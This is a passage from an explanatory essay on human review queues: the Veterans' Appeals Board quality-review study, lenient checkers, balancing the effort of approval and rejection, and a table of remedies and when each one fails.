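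From 2003 to 2016, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5 to 10% of draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. One aim was to reduce remands, in which a higher court sends a case back to the Board. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) uses the random selection to compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands.

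The main reason is that the lawyers used a much more lenient standard than the court. In the same decisions, they found inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back about three quarters of them. The Board reported that 91 to 95% of its decisions were accurate, so the team objected to fewer than one draft in ten, and the rest would have gone out unchanged even if judges had perfectly corrected every draft the team objected to.

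Ho and colleagues conclude that the review was ineffective "likely by design". The Board used the team's findings to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, so stricter reviewers would have made the Board look worse. David Ames, who once ran the review office and helped write the study, told Stanford News (*Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, 2019) that talented lawyers were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

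After the study, the Board still counted only errors it considered "undebatable", according to Curda (2023) in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony from the congressional audit office. Judges could ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board did not track whether they had corrected the errors. It sampled enough cases to estimate its yearly accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points, but only under that lenient definition of an error.

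The experiment compares reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones, so it can't detect whether the chance of being selected for review made judges more careful with every draft, which would have improved both groups equally. A remand also doesn't mean that the veteran should have won. About three quarters of the court's reasons for remands concerned poor explanations, and Board officials told the auditors that the standard for explanations is subjective.

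A review that corrects only the decisions it samples can't do much for a whole queue. If it covers 5% of cases, it can fix at most 5% of the errors. To do more, it has to identify common mistakes and make sure reviewers stop making them in the other 95%. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that agencies won't manage this alone and also need outside oversight.

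### Changing the effort and the order

One remedy that doesn't require more time or staff is to make approval and rejection take equally long. In the effort model's earlier example, this keeps the threshold at 0.17 instead of letting it rise from 0.25 to 0.5 as the queue grows.

Speeding up the slower decision would remove the bias toward the faster one. For example, a moderation team could let reviewers remove a post with one click and have software suggest the rule it broke. Slowing down the faster decision would also work, but it would take time that reviewers don't have. Cigna went too far by making it easier to refuse a flagged claim than to approve it. The evidence for speeding up the slower decision is indirect, because it comes from the model and from cases like Cigna's, where other things changed too.

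Requiring reviewers to write reasons makes them look at an item, but it takes time. If five reviewers have 1,800 minutes for 600 items, and reasons take one minute to write, explaining every decision uses a third of their time. Explaining only the decisions on the 60 riskiest items uses about 3%. The requirement should cover both approvals and rejections of those items, or it will push reviewers towards the decision that needs no explanation. Courts and benefits agencies have less freedom to leave decisions unexplained, because people have a right to know why they lost.

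Managers can also assign items centrally, which stops people from leaving the hard items for later. It also saves the time reviewers spend choosing items, which slowed the radiologists Ibanez and colleagues studied. Reviewers should still be able to move an urgent item forward. When work piles up before deadlines, managers can reward prompt decisions. At the US patent office, this spread the work out without a measurable loss of accuracy.

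### When each remedy fails

| Remedy | Best evidence | Cost or side effect | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer items | curl's experience; no controlled test | Loses some good submissions | People can open new accounts, or the fee deters those with good cases |
| Cap on speed | Two studies of three screeners each: fewer abnormal slides found above 100 a day | 43% more staff to go from 100 slides to 70 | Managers treat the cap as a target, or nobody adds staff and the backlog grows |
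| Triage | MASAI: 44% less reading, no clear rise in interval cancers | Unflagged items get less attention | The flags are little better than chance, or nobody audits the rest |
| Second reader | Coolen and colleagues: 13% more cancers found | Twice the reading; 6.5 false alarms per additional cancer | The second reader defers to the first or overlooks the same things |
| Planted items | Experiments on rare targets: more caught, more false alarms | About 8% of review time in the example | Reviewers recognise them, or approving one could do harm |
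| Correcting sampled decisions | Ho and colleagues: no effect on remands | Experienced lawyers' time | The checkers are lenient, or judges can ignore them |
| Equal effort for both decisions | The effort model and indirect evidence | Less explanation for the people affected | Reviewers fear one kind of mistake far more than the other |
| Central assignment | Ibanez and colleagues: choosing scans slowed radiologists down | Less use of reviewers' own knowledge | The software can't tell which items are urgent |
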